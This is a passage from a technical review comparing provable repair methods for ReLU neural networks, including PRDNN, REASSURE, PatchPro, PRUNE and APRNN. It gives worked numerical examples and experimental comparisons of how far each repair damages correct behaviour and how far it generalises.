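The output at 0.5 must not exceed −0.4, so Δa must be at least −0.2. The output at 1 from the left must not fall below −0.8, so Δa must be at most −0.2. Δa is therefore −0.2, and with no other change the remaining two outputs are −0.8 and −0.7, which the specification permits. Sotoudeh and Thakur print the left-hand expression for both copies of x = 1, but the answer is the same. PRDNN keeps the bend at 1 and repairs the two pieces together, whereas APRNN had to make the network affine over the whole interval.

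Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the specification and the number of corners. However, the number of linear regions can grow exponentially, and their software lists the regions only for one- and two-dimensional sets of inputs.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers in-place region repair, the problem of deciding whether some change to at most k weights gives a permitted output for every input in a set. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Most researchers believe that this class includes problems harder than any in NP. The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in the class.

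### The price is a jump in the output

In the point-repair example, the repaired function is −1.6x for x from 0 to 1 and 0.533x − 1 beyond 1, so the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.467 at x = 1. The activation channel still switches the third neuron on at x = 1, but the neuron's total in the value channel there is now 2.133 − 1 = 1.133 instead of zero, which is the size of the jump.

No ReLU network computes this function exactly, because the function has jumps. A ReLU's output changes continuously with its input, and so does any weighted sum or chain of ReLUs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) showed the converse, that ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function. PRDNN's repairs of ReLU networks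 are always piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute any repair that has no jumps, though it may need a different architecture. An ordinary network can also approximate a jump with a steep ramp, but its values on the ramp will be wrong.

Minimising the weight change does nothing to limit the jump. If the program minimises the largest change instead of the total, it raises a by 0.6 and both w and b by 0.68, and the jump grows to 1.36. In this small network, one more linear condition, Δw + Δb = 0, removes the jump by making the third value neuron's total zero at x = 1. The smallest repair is then Δa = 0.6, Δw = 3.4 and Δb = −3.4:

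| x | original | smallest total change | smallest total change without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| just below 1 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| just above 1 | −1 | −0.467 | −1.6 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.067 | 1.2 |

The total weight change is more than four times as large, and the output at x = 2 moves twice as far from the original. But the result is an ordinary ReLU network, because the third neuron would switch on at x = 1 even without the activation channel. The region repair above also produces an ordinary ReLU network, so it is an in-place edit that lowers a from 1 to 0.8.

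In deeper networks, jumps can appear at the switching points of the edited layer and every hidden layer after it, because partner neurons in those layers may have different totals. In earlier layers, partners still have equal totals, so a value neuron's total is zero exactly when its partner switches, and the switch causes no jump.

Fu and Li count continuity among the requirements for a good repair, and PRDNN is the only one of the five methods they compare that fails it. A classifier's label already changes abruptly from one input to the next, so a jump in the scores may do little harm unless it changes the winning label. A jump is more serious for a controller that outputs a steering angle. In the example, the inputs 0.999 and 1.001 give outputs that differ by about 1.13, which is more than the original network's output varies over all inputs between 0 and 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest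 converting the repaired network back into a standard one while keeping the specification satisfied, but leave this to future work.

### Repairing the last layer is an in-place edit

The jumps disappear when PRDNN edits the output layer, which has no activation function. The hidden layers have the same weights in both channels, so the output layer receives the same inputs as in the original network and multiplies them by its new weights. Copying those weights into the original network therefore gives the same function as the repaired network, without the activation channel that would otherwise double the number of parameters.

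The reverse also holds, since any in-place edit of the output layer is a decoupled repair with the same outputs. For this layer, PRDNN's linear program for point repair is the one Goldberger and colleagues had already described. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple method that computes bounds on the features of all inputs that should receive the same decision, then uses a solver to find new weights for the final classification layer. The method would be the same for a decoupled network.

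PRDNN repaired the ACAS Xu network so that ten two-dimensional slices of its input space satisfied φ8. The repair changed only the last layer, and PRDNN returned ⊥ for the other layers. This shows that checking corners works for region repair, but it doesn't show a benefit from separating the channels, because the equivalence means the repaired network could run as an ordinary one. Any such benefit has to come from repairing earlier layers. The digit classifier gives some evidence of it, since repairing the hidden layer before the output layer reduced accuracy on clean digits less than repairing the output layer did.

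### Decoupled repair since 2023

A non-exhaustive search found no work since 2023 that uses or extends decoupled repair. Thakur's own group turned to in-place editing, and in their ProGrad paper, Tao and Thakur call APRNN and PREPARED the state of the art in provable editing.

Like APRNN, ProGrad keeps the activation pattern constant at each listed input but lets the linear piece around that input move as the weights change. PRDNN keeps every piece where it was in the original network. This makes any single layer easy to repair, but PRDNN can't correct a fault that requires moving a boundary between pieces.

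## The case for adding a guarded patch

A patch module adds a correction to the original network's output, and a guard keeps that correction at zero for inputs away from the fault, so their outputs stay exactly the same. Deleting the patch restores the original network. Most patches are small neural networks, though some for controllers are circuits.

REASSURE, a tool by Fu and Li, is the main example of guarded patching for ReLU networks. They claim that, for any faulty input, it finds a patch that corrects the output. In their experiments, it disturbed correct outputs less than earlier methods.

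### How REASSURE builds a patch

1. **Find the faulty linear region.** REASSURE runs the network on the faulty input and records which neurons are on. Inside the linear region, each neuron's total is an affine function of the input, and a backward pass through the network gives its slope. A neuron that is on contributes the inequality "total ≥ 0", and a neuron that is off contributes "total ≤ 0". The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these. An ACAS Xu network gives 300 inequalities, plus ten for the limits of its five inputs, though many are redundant.

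2. **Build the guard.** Write one of the inequalities as z ≥ 0, where z is an affine function of the input. Two ReLUs compute

   n(z) = max(0, γz + 1) − max(0, γz).

   This equals 1 if z ≥ 0, then falls in a straight line to 0 at z = −1/γ and stays there. For m inequalities, the support network outputs

   s = max(0, n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ − m + 1).

Inside the region every term is 1, so s = 1. If an input violates even one inequality by 1/γ, s falls to 0. The slope γ therefore sets the width of the band around the region over which the patch fades out.

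3. **Solve for the correction.** The correction is an affine function p(x) = Cx + d. As in a decoupled region repair, it is enough to check the region's corners if the permitted outputs form a convex set. A linear program finds the C and d that meet the requirement at every corner and keep the largest value of |p| on the region as small as possible. In many dimensions there are too many corners to list, but a standard technique from robust optimisation expresses the same condition through the region's inequalities.

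4. **Combine the two.** The patch outputs

   max(0, p − K(1 − s)) − max(0, −p − K(1 − s)),

   where K is at least as large as |p| for every possible input. This reduces the size of the correction by K(1 − s) and stops at zero. Where s = 1 the patch outputs p, and where s = 0 it outputs nothing.

With the formula in step 4, the repaired network is still an ordinary ReLU network, and its output has no jumps, unlike a decoupled network's output. Multiplying p by s would be a simpler way to fade the correction, but a ReLU network can't compute that product exactly, because the product of two functions that both vary with the input is not piecewise linear.

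### The two-input example

Fu and Li illustrate the method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

The output must lie between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9), where both neurons are on, it is 2.6. In the linear region containing that input, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. This reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1), so any correction must subtract at least 1 at that corner.

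The paper prints the patch −½x₁ − ½x₂, which subtracts exactly 1 at (1, 1). But it also subtracts 0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4), where the output is already 0, and so pushes the output below the permitted range. The same happens for a small triangle of inputs next to that corner, all of which were correct before. This is a slip in the worked numbers and not in the method, because the linear program checks every corner. A method in the paper's appendix gives the patch −f/3, which is equally large at its largest and meets the requirement:

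| corner | original output | with the printed patch | with −f/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

For example, suppose γ = 10 and K = 1. The input (0.49, 1) lies just outside the region, since 2x₁ − x₂ is −0.02. The support there is 0.8, so the patch shrinks the correction by 0.2, from −0.49 to −0.29, and the output goes from 1.49 to 1.20. At (0.44, 1) the support is 0 and the output stays at 1.44.

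In this example any γ is safe. Outside the faulty region, the original output is between 0 and 2, and it would stay in that range even with the full correction. The faded output always lies between the original and fully corrected outputs, so it stays in that range too.

### Patching the running example

The point repair in the running example requires N(0.5) to lie between −1 and −0.8, and N(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. The two points are in different linear regions, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, so each region needs its own correction. Because each point is in the middle of its region, the smallest affine correction is a constant, as a sloping one would be larger at one end. The corrections are −0.3 in the left region and +0.8 in the right.

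The two regions share the border at x = 1, and adding two separate patches would make them interfere. The left patch would still be fading out between 1 and 1.1, so N(1.05) would be −0.35 instead of −0.2. REASSURE instead stitches the patches together. It applies the left region's correction of −0.3 to both regions and then adds the difference, +1.1, on the right region alone. To guard several regions at once, it takes the largest of their supports. With γ = 10 the result is:

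| x | original | patched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 |

Both points are now right. The extra correction grows from 0 to 1.1 between x = 0.9 and x = 1, so the output rises steeply there, from −1.2 to −0.2. The decoupled repair jumped by 1.13 at x = 1, and the patch replaces that jump with a ramp of similar height. A larger γ makes the ramp narrower and steeper.

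For inputs below −0.1, the patch is zero and the output is unchanged, whereas the in-place repair with the smallest weight changes lowered the output at every negative input. The patch changes the output by at most 0.8. No repair can have a smaller maximum change, because N(1.5) has to rise by at least 0.8. Fu and Li call their repairs minimal in the sense that they minimize this largest change in the output, not the change in the weights.

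The region repair of the same network needs no ramp. N(x) must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. One of the smallest corrections adds 0.2x on the left region and 0.2 on the right. The two corrections agree at x = 1, so the repaired output has no jump there. It follows −0.8x up to x = 1 and stays at −0.8 from there to x = 2.

### Why a patch always exists

A decoupled repair of a given layer may be impossible, but REASSURE's linear program always has a solution. The original network f is affine on the faulty region, so for any permitted output c, the correction p = c − f is also affine, and adding it makes the output equal to c on the whole region. This repair is crude, and the linear program usually finds a smaller one.

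The argument assumes that one set of permitted outputs applies to the whole region. In the three-point example of Tao and colleagues, the points lie in a single linear region, but no affine function can meet all their different requirements. REASSURE's single correction for that region would therefore fail, just as PRDNN does. One could cut the region between the points and patch each piece separately, because the support network works for any set defined by linear inequalities.

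### Testing the guarantee in the fading band

The patch fades out inside regions that were not faulty. Fu and Li prove that if such a region met the specification before the repair, it still does afterwards, provided γ is large enough.

A small γ can cause errors in the neighbouring region. Suppose the correction is −0.3 at the border and the neighbouring region's own output is −x at distance x from it. If outputs down to −0.5 are permitted, the neighbour is correct up to x = 0.5. With γ = 1, the patch still subtracts 0.15 at x = 0.5, so the output is −0.65, which is not permitted. With γ = 10, the patch fades out by x = 0.1, and the output never falls below −0.3 between the border and that point.

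Fu and Li prove that a safe γ exists but leave a bound on it to future work. Such a bound would have to depend on how steeply the network's output changes next to the region and on how sharp the region's corners are, because an input near a sharp corner can be some distance outside the region and still violate each inequality only slightly. Until someone derives it, a user has to choose γ and then check the neighbouring regions.

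The proof also treats the patch as having one output. A single faded output always lies between the original value and the fully corrected one, so if both are permitted, the faded output is too. With several outputs, the faded output can break a requirement that the original and fully corrected outputs both meet, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Suppose a network has two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and 2y₂ must be at least y₁. Suppose also that near the border of the faulty region the original output is (0, 0), the correction is (2, 1) and K = 2. The original output and the fully corrected output, (2, 1), both meet the requirement. Where the support is 0.75, the patch subtracts 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 from each part of the correction, so the output is (1.5, 0.5). This breaks the requirement, because 2y₂ is 1 and y₁ is 1.5.

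The failure happens because the patch takes the same amount off both corrections, so the faded output leaves the straight line between the original and the corrected output. The tie at (0, 0) isn't the cause, since an original output of (0, 0.1) fails in the same way. A larger γ narrows the band but doesn't prevent the failure, because the support still passes through 0.75 somewhere in the band. Requirements that limit each output separately are safe, because each output stays between its original and corrected values.

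Classification requirements mostly hold in the band too. The patch shrinks every correction by the same amount and stops at zero, so the gap between two corrections can narrow but never widen or change sign. In the band, the right label's lead over a rival therefore lies between its lead in the original network and its lead under the full correction, and it is positive if both of those are.

This argument holds only if the full correction gives the right label at the input in question, but the linear program checked this only inside the faulty region. Just outside, the right label may score slightly below another label. A larger γ shrinks that gap but doesn't remove it. Requiring the right label to outscore the others by a margin inside the region solves the problem, provided γ is large enough.

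### Trained patches with an external guard

A linear region of a large network can be tiny. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) repaired handwritten-digit classifiers that failed on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause an error. They then tested the repaired classifiers on other adversarial examples close to the same images. On the smaller of their fully connected networks, with no pixel changed by more than 0.05, REASSURE's patches corrected 7% to 11% of these.

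Their own tool, PatchPro, repairs a whole neighbourhood of an image at once. The neighbourhood is the box of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius r, and every image in the box must get the same label. PatchPro adds one small patch network for each box. An indicator outside the original network checks whether an input is in the box and, if it is, adds that patch's output to the original network's output.

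PatchPro trains the patches by gradient descent on a loss computed with the verifier DeepPoly. For each incorrect label, DeepPoly computes an affine function of the input that bounds from above, throughout the box, that label's score minus the correct label's score. The maximum of an affine function over a box is easy to compute, and the loss is the sum of the positive maxima. Training changes only the patches' weights. A loss of zero proves the repair, because no incorrect label then scores higher than the correct one anywhere in the box. If training stalls, PatchPro cuts the worst boxes in half, as ProRepair does, and continues. If the loss is still positive after a fixed number of rounds, PatchPro returns the current network without a proof.

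The indicator is either 1 or 0, so the repaired network's output can jump at the edge of a box. Where two boxes overlap, the network adds both patches, although PatchPro trains each one separately. Suppose that at such an input the correct label leads by 3, and each patch alone reduces the lead by 2. Either patch alone leaves the correct label ahead by 1, but both together leave it behind by 1. Overlaps should be rare when the boxes are small.

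Once the guard detects that an input is in a box with a single correct label, a constant patch that adds a large enough number to that label's score always succeeds. A table that returned the right label for each box would give the same labels as the trained patches. A table would not be enough for a specification such as φ2 for ACAS Xu, which doesn't prescribe one advisory, and PatchPro proved φ2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks. For image classifiers, the case for training patches depends on whether they help outside the boxes.

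For an input outside every box, PatchPro heuristically takes the original network's label for the input and adds every patch that it trained on an image with that label. These patches all favour the same label, so they can make the network's answer harder to change but will rarely correct a wrong one.

The heuristic works as intended only if it is applied to the unaltered image first. If an adversarial example arrives alone, the original network mislabels it, and PatchPro adds the patches for that wrong label. Chi and colleagues therefore assign patches to the unaltered image and keep them for everything in its neighbourhood. For adversarial examples that arrive alone, they suggest a separate detector. Relying on the unaltered image limits what their tests on new images show. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their two repaired networks resisted attack on 93.4% and 88.3% of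 test images, equal to the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. The attacks apparently failed on every image that the network had classified correctly, but a system that has the network's label for the unaltered image could match this result by returning that label.

For larger image classifiers, PatchPro places the patch near the end of the network, where it takes the earlier layers' features as input. It estimates the range of those features in each neighbourhood by running attacks. An image in the neighbourhood could produce features outside this range, so the proof does not hold for this version. The indicator still checks the image itself, and the patch stays off outside the neighbourhoods unless the heuristic adds it.

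### Patches that make a network forget

A guarded patch can also introduce a fault on purpose. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained network, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their records. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with REASSURE's construction. They choose a wrong label at random, find the smallest affine correction that makes the network predict that label throughout the deleted example's linear region, and guard the correction with a support network. They patch only the final fully connected layers, so the region contains feature vectors rather than raw images.

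To delete many examples, PRUNE groups them into clusters and solves for one correction at each cluster's centre. It then tests that correction on the whole cluster. Each example that now gets a wrong label receives its own support network, and the rest go into another round. The process stops when it has handled a chosen share of the examples. In the journal version of *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) extend their conference paper to removing a whole class of data. They also test whether an attacker can tell that the deleted examples were in the training set.

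Li and colleagues certify only that the network mislabels the deleted example. Retraining without the data, the usual standard for unlearning, has a much smaller effect. When they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without 100 of its photographs, its accuracy on those photographs fell by 10 percentage points, because it had learned to recognise them from similar ones. PRUNE lowered it by 92 points. They prefer the larger drop because an outsider who can only query the network can check it. However, if a network fails on one ordinary photograph but succeeds on similar ones, an attacker may suspect that someone had that photograph deleted.

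According to the theorem for a single deleted example, the network's output on every other training example stays the same. This can't hold if another example lies in the same linear region or in the fading band. The printed formula also sets K to the largest size of the correction inside the region, but the patch vanishes elsewhere only if K bounds the correction's size on all inputs. For a correction equal to x on the region from 0 to 1, the formula gives K = 1. At x = 3 the support is 0, but the patch still adds max(0, 3 − 1) = 2.

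In the experiments, the patches did affect other data. Deleting 500 photographs from the CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy on the remaining training photographs by 5.6 percentage points, so it misclassified about 2,800 more of them, over five for each one deleted. Accuracy on test photographs fell by 4 points. On the handwritten digits, deleting 500 images lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on the remaining training images and did not lower it on the test set. Li and colleagues don't say why CIFAR-10 fared worse. Shared regions, the fading band and the choice of K could all contribute.

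Keeping the original network lets an engineer remove a bad patch after a repair, but it is a weakness when the patch is used for unlearning. Anyone who has the file can delete the patch and recover the original network, including whatever it learned from the deleted data. PRUNE's tests don't cover this, because Li and colleagues assume that the auditor can query the network but can't see its parameters.

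## Which design leaves correct behaviour alone

A guarded patch changes the output only near the faulty inputs, while in-place and decoupled repairs can change it anywhere. Published experiments support this, but they also show that guarded patches correct little beyond the inputs listed for repair. Most of these experiments come from the papers that introduced PRDNN, REASSURE and APRNN, and each team ran its rivals' tools itself.

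### Decoupled repair against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with fine-tuning on three tasks. When repairing SqueezeNet on the 752 photographs it had misclassified, PRDNN's best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning all the weights lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points. With 100, 200 and 400 photographs, PRDNN lowered accuracy by 3.6, 1.1 and 5.1 points, and fine-tuning lowered it by at least 8.2 points each time.

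The test slightly favours PRDNN because Sotoudeh and Thakur report the layer with the lowest drawdown, chosen using the same 500 or so images that give the final figure. Someone who had to choose a layer in advance might do worse, because repairs to early layers reduce accuracy far more than repairs to late ones. Still, the gap between PRDNN and fine-tuning is about 40 images out of 500, probably too large to come from the choice of layer alone.

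For the foggy digits, each requirement covered the straight line between a clean digit and its foggy version, so that every amount of fog in between had to get the same label. These are the results with 100 lines, in percentage points:

| repair | lost on clean digits | gained on foggy digits |
|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second hidden layer | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| PRDNN, output layer | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 |
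| fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur write that fine-tuning sometimes generalises slightly better but has higher drawdown. Their figures are more favourable to fine-tuning than this suggests. At the lower learning rate, it beat the output-layer repair on both measures. It lost 0.8 points more than the hidden-layer repair on clean digits but gained 17 points more on foggy ones. Fine-tuning did much worse at the higher learning rate, and with 50 lines it never converged and lost 85 points. On this task, PRDNN's advantages are that its repair is proven for every point on the lines and that it does not depend on a learning rate.

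PRDNN's output-layer repair of the ten ACAS Xu slices broke none of the 5,466 sampled points that had been correct, and it corrected 5,176 (94.69%) of the 5,466 counterexamples outside the repair set. Fine-tuning corrected 5,250 of those counterexamples but broke 650 of the correct points.

Fine-tuning needs a finite list of examples, so Sotoudeh and Thakur sampled points from the slices. The original network got only 3 of them wrong, so fine-tuning had few errors to learn from. Even so, one variant, which changes a single layer and stops early, did well on the test points. When it changed either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 counterexamples and made fewer than 1% of the correct points wrong. But it got between 10 and 50 of its training points wrong, so it had not repaired the slices. The test points cover only φ8, so these results don't show whether the repairs changed advisories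 elsewhere.

### Guarded patches against the other designs

Fu and Li ran REASSURE against PRDNN, fine-tuning and retraining on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 98.0% test accuracy. They repaired between 10 and 100 test images that the network had misclassified, and then measured accuracy on the test set:

| images repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN | retraining | fine-tuning |
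|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 81.9% |

REASSURE's whole improvement in accuracy comes from the repaired images. The test set has 10,000 images, so repairing 100 of them adds one percentage point, which is exactly how much accuracy rose. Errors fell from about 200 to about 100. The other rows match in the same way. To within rounding, the patches neither corrected nor broke any other test image.

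The same overlap makes PRDNN look better than it was. Its 100 repaired images added a point to its accuracy, so the fall from 98.0% to 96.1% means it lost about 2.9 points on the other images. The fine-tuning column comes from a single learning rate, and results from fine-tuning on the foggy digits depended heavily on the rate chosen. Retraining, which needs the original training data, did about as well as REASSURE throughout. With 20 repaired images, its accuracy rose by 0.4 points, twice what those images alone would add.

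Fu and Li also removed watermarks from a classifier with 96.8% accuracy and compared REASSURE with the in-place edits of Goldberger and colleagues. REASSURE kept the accuracy at 96.8% however many watermarks it removed. The in-place edits reduced it to 87.5% after one watermark, 57.1% after five and 5.1% after 100, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. Fu and Li could not run the code for the in-place method, so they evaluated repaired networks that its developers had published. The 87.5% suggests that these networks came from the version that minimises the largest weight change, which lost more accuracy on average than the version that minimises the total change.

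A guarded patch is very well suited to removing a watermark. The owner chooses the watermark images at random and labels them arbitrarily, so the images share no fault that a repair could also correct on other inputs.

The collision-avoidance test used HCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs. The requirement was to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and the network broke it in 87 linear regions. To look for side effects, Fu and Li took 79 regions where the network correctly advised a strong left turn for an intruder on the right. These are the results after repairing all 87 faulty regions:

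| repair | accuracy (97.9% before) | correct regions broken |
|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 97.8% | 0% |
| PRDNN, first hidden layer | 85.6% | 0% |
| PRDNN, output layer | 70.5% | 66% |

With only 20 or 50 regions repaired, the hidden-layer version broke 8% of the correct regions.

Editing the output layer caused no loss in Sotoudeh and Thakur's ACAS Xu test but a 27-point loss in Fu and Li's. The two tests used different networks, specifications and measures. Fu and Li counted every advisory in the training data, while Sotoudeh and Thakur checked only whether sampled points satisfied φ8. A repaired network can satisfy one safety property everywhere and still give many worse advisories.

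The last comparison used AlexNet, an older image classifier, cut down to ten labels. REASSURE built its patches on the features from a late layer instead of on the image. The guard therefore no longer limited which images a patch affected, because very different images can have similar features. With REASSURE, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.5% after 10 repairs and to 81.3% after both 20 and 50. With PRDNN, which edited the output layer, it fell to 68.9% after 50. Retraining kept accuracy higher than REASSURE did after 20 repairs (82.9%) and after 50 (82.1%), but at 50 it corrected only 96% of the faulty photographs.

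### In-place edits against both

Tao and colleagues measured generalisation as well as drawdown. They repaired 100 foggy digits in each of three classifiers, then tested 9,000 other foggy digits and the 10,000 clean ones. In all three networks, REASSURE did not lower accuracy on the clean digits or raise it on the other foggy ones. The lookup table had the same result and took under a second to build, while REASSURE took from 8 minutes to more than 4 hours.

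APRNN and PRDNN both gained on foggy digits and lost on clean ones. To weigh the two against each other, suppose that a share q of the inputs in use are foggy. If a repair gains G points on foggy inputs and loses D points on clean ones, overall accuracy changes by

qG − (1 − q)D,

which is positive when q is greater than D/(D + G). The last column gives this break-even share, calculated from the measured losses and gains:

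| network | tool | lost on clean (D) | gained on foggy (G) | break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 wide | APRNN | 1.28 | 31.53 | 4% |
| | PRDNN | 2.13 | 23.34 | 8% |
| 9 layers, 100 wide | APRNN | 2.72 | 19.13 | 12% |
| | PRDNN | 9.55 | 9.18 | 51% |
| 9 layers, 200 wide | APRNN | 1.38 | 24.69 | 5% |
| | PRDNN | 3.92 | 6.55 | 37% |

On the middle network, PRDNN's repair improves overall accuracy only if more than half of all inputs are foggy, while APRNN's improves it if more than about one in eight are. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which would be wrong for an aircraft. Even after the best of these repairs, the network still misclassifies about half of the foggy digits, since its accuracy on them started below 20%.

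The middle network also gives the most direct comparison of the two designs, because both tools edited the weights of the same layer to repair the same images. APRNN lost less than a third as much as PRDNN and gained twice as much. Separating the channels may not have caused the damage, because APRNN also adjusts the biases of later layers and is designed to keep the outputs at the repair points close to their old values.

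APRNN gave similar results on two much larger image classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19. Repairing them on 50 photographs lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 0.02 and 1.33 points, while PRDNN ran out of memory. After a repair on 50 foggy photographs, accuracy rose by 19 and 23 points on the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog. This is a narrow test of generalisation because it used no new photographs.

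APRNN's low drawdown does not extend to smooth activation functions. Repairing 100 foggy digits in a network with Hardswish lowered accuracy on clean digits by 25 points and raised it on foggy ones by 25. With GELU, a smooth function common in transformers, accuracy fell 42 points on clean digits and rose 14 on foggy ones. Tao and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

On ACAS Xu, APRNN and PRDNN each repaired 24 small boxes of inputs for five safety properties at once. APRNN corrected all 169,625 violations sampled outside the boxes, and PRDNN corrected 92.58%. But of the 283,772,487 sampled points that had been safe before repair, 0.60% (about 1.7 million) broke a property after APRNN's repair, and 0.45% (about 1.3 million) did after PRDNN's, which edited only the output layer. If the safe and violating points were sampled equally densely, each repair created roughly ten times as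 many violations outside the boxes as it removed there.

A second repair avoided this by adding the inputs the network already handled correctly to the specification. Tao and colleagues divided the input space covered by the five properties into 27,600 pieces and had APRNN repair them all together, so the repaired network satisfies all five properties throughout that space. In principle, any design can protect known requirements this way if its solver can handle the extra constraints. This method doesn't protect behaviour that nobody has specified, such as choosing the better of two permitted advisories.

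### Why exact locality prevents generalisation

A repair that is local in Fu and Li's strict sense can't correct errors in linear regions that don't touch the repaired one.

Whether this matters depends on how many regions the fault covers. Fu and Li are right that a patch generalises to every faulty input in its own region, and 87 patches covered the whole fault in HCAS, which has three inputs. A digit image has 784 inputs, so another foggy digit will almost never fall in the same region, and each of the 100 patches corrects little beyond the image that produced it.

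Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of an 8 that a nine-layer classifier got wrong and rotated each one by seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. The specification required the label 8 for every blend of an image's seven versions. REASSURE cannot list all the faulty regions in such a set, so they gave it 500 points in 500 different regions. They then tested on the same five images, rotated in one-degree steps. Accuracy was 36% before the repair, and REASSURE did not improve it. With the same 500 points, APRNN raised it by 52 percentage points, and raised accuracy on other foggy 8s by 49.

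APRNN lost no accuracy on clean digits in this test. So although exact locality rules out generalisation, a repair without it can still preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Whether a repair does harm depends on whether the inputs it changes by accident share the fault. The generalisation sets test this only partly, because every image in both is an 8. A network that had learned to call most foggy digits 8 would also score well on them, and testing on clean digits would not reveal the error.

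A patch with a wider guard can apply to more inputs. The AlexNet patches guarded a region of features, and Fu and Li suggest that this could generalise better when there are many faults to repair. They did not measure generalisation on AlexNet. Drawdown there was up to 1.8 points, larger than in their other tests, as one would expect if a wider guard takes in more inputs that were already correct.

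### How the choice of layer affects the results

The choice of layer to repair can matter as much as the choice of tool. On SqueezeNet, PRDNN lost the least correct behaviour when it repaired late layers. On the foggy digits and HCAS, it lost less when it repaired a hidden layer than when it repaired the output layer. No obvious rule predicts which layer is best, and a comparison that reports only one layer may show a tool's best or worst result.

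Fu and Li report results for both layers on HCAS, but only for the first hidden layer on the digits and only for the output layer on AlexNet. On the digits, they found that PRDNN lost about 2.9 points on the unrepaired images. That figure is probably fair, because Tao and colleagues found a loss of 2.1 points when they repaired the first layer of a similar network with their own version of PRDNN.

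Five of the PRDNN results are output-layer edits, which an ordinary network with new weights could reproduce exactly. These are the second of the two foggy-digit repairs, the ACAS Xu slices, the ACAS Xu boxes, the AlexNet photographs and the worse of the two HCAS repairs. Their losses range from 0 to 27 points. These results are evidence about editing the output layer in place, not about separating activations from values.

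### Comparisons by other researchers

In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2025) ran 16 repair methods on five image classifiers under the same conditions. They tested REASSURE but not PRDNN or APRNN, though their survey lists both. They repaired each network with half of its usual test images and tested it on the other half, so the repaired images cannot raise the score as they did in Fu and Li's digit test. They criticise the evaluations of two other methods for overlap between repair and test images.

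A comparison of 16 repair methods measured how often each one made the network misclassify test images it had classified correctly, and how often each corrected existing errors. It then sorted the methods into groups that differed significantly. REASSURE was in the third-best group for new errors. Only GenMuNN and VERE introduced fewer, and they also corrected the fewest existing errors. The three methods that corrected the most all retrain the network in some way, and they ranked well below REASSURE for new errors. The trade-off between correcting other errors and preserving correct answers therefore appears across designs that have little else in common.

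REASSURE introduced few new errors, so its rank near the bottom for overall accuracy is hard to explain. It needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, so it ran on fewer networks than most of its rivals, which may explain the low rank. In tests by You and colleagues, methods that retrain or fine-tune on chosen or altered data raised accuracy by 0.17% on average. The two methods they class as layer-level, REASSURE and 3M-DNN, lowered it by 0.50%, and methods that adjust individual neurons lowered it by 1.01%. No method achieved the best repair while also raising accuracy and avoiding damage to other properties, such as fairness and resistance to attack.

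APRNN has done worse in other researchers' tests than in its own. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired two image classifiers against adversarial examples. APRNN's repairs lowered accuracy by as much as 33.98%, while their own tool, SHARPEN, lowered it by 0.66% on one network and 0.37% on the other. SHARPEN estimates which neurons contribute most to the fault and adjusts their weights with an evolutionary search, without proving anything about the result.

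Sun and colleagues were testing a competing method, as were Ma and colleagues when they found that APRNN lost about 40% in a backdoor repair. Even so, both results are very different from the losses of one to three points on foggy digits. Ma and colleagues' objection to editing the last layers could also explain the adversarial result, because an attack works by giving an image features that the network associates with another label. If a repair changes that association, ordinary images with those features can be mislabelled.

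## What can be proved, and for how large a network

The gains and losses above come from test sets, so they describe only the tested inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in the specification. Repair tools differ in which inputs their proofs can cover and in whether a failed search shows that no repair exists.

### What each tool guarantees

| tool | the proof covers | what it changes | what it minimises | what a failed search proves |
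|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues' search | listed inputs | one layer | weight change | no change to that layer up to a given size works |
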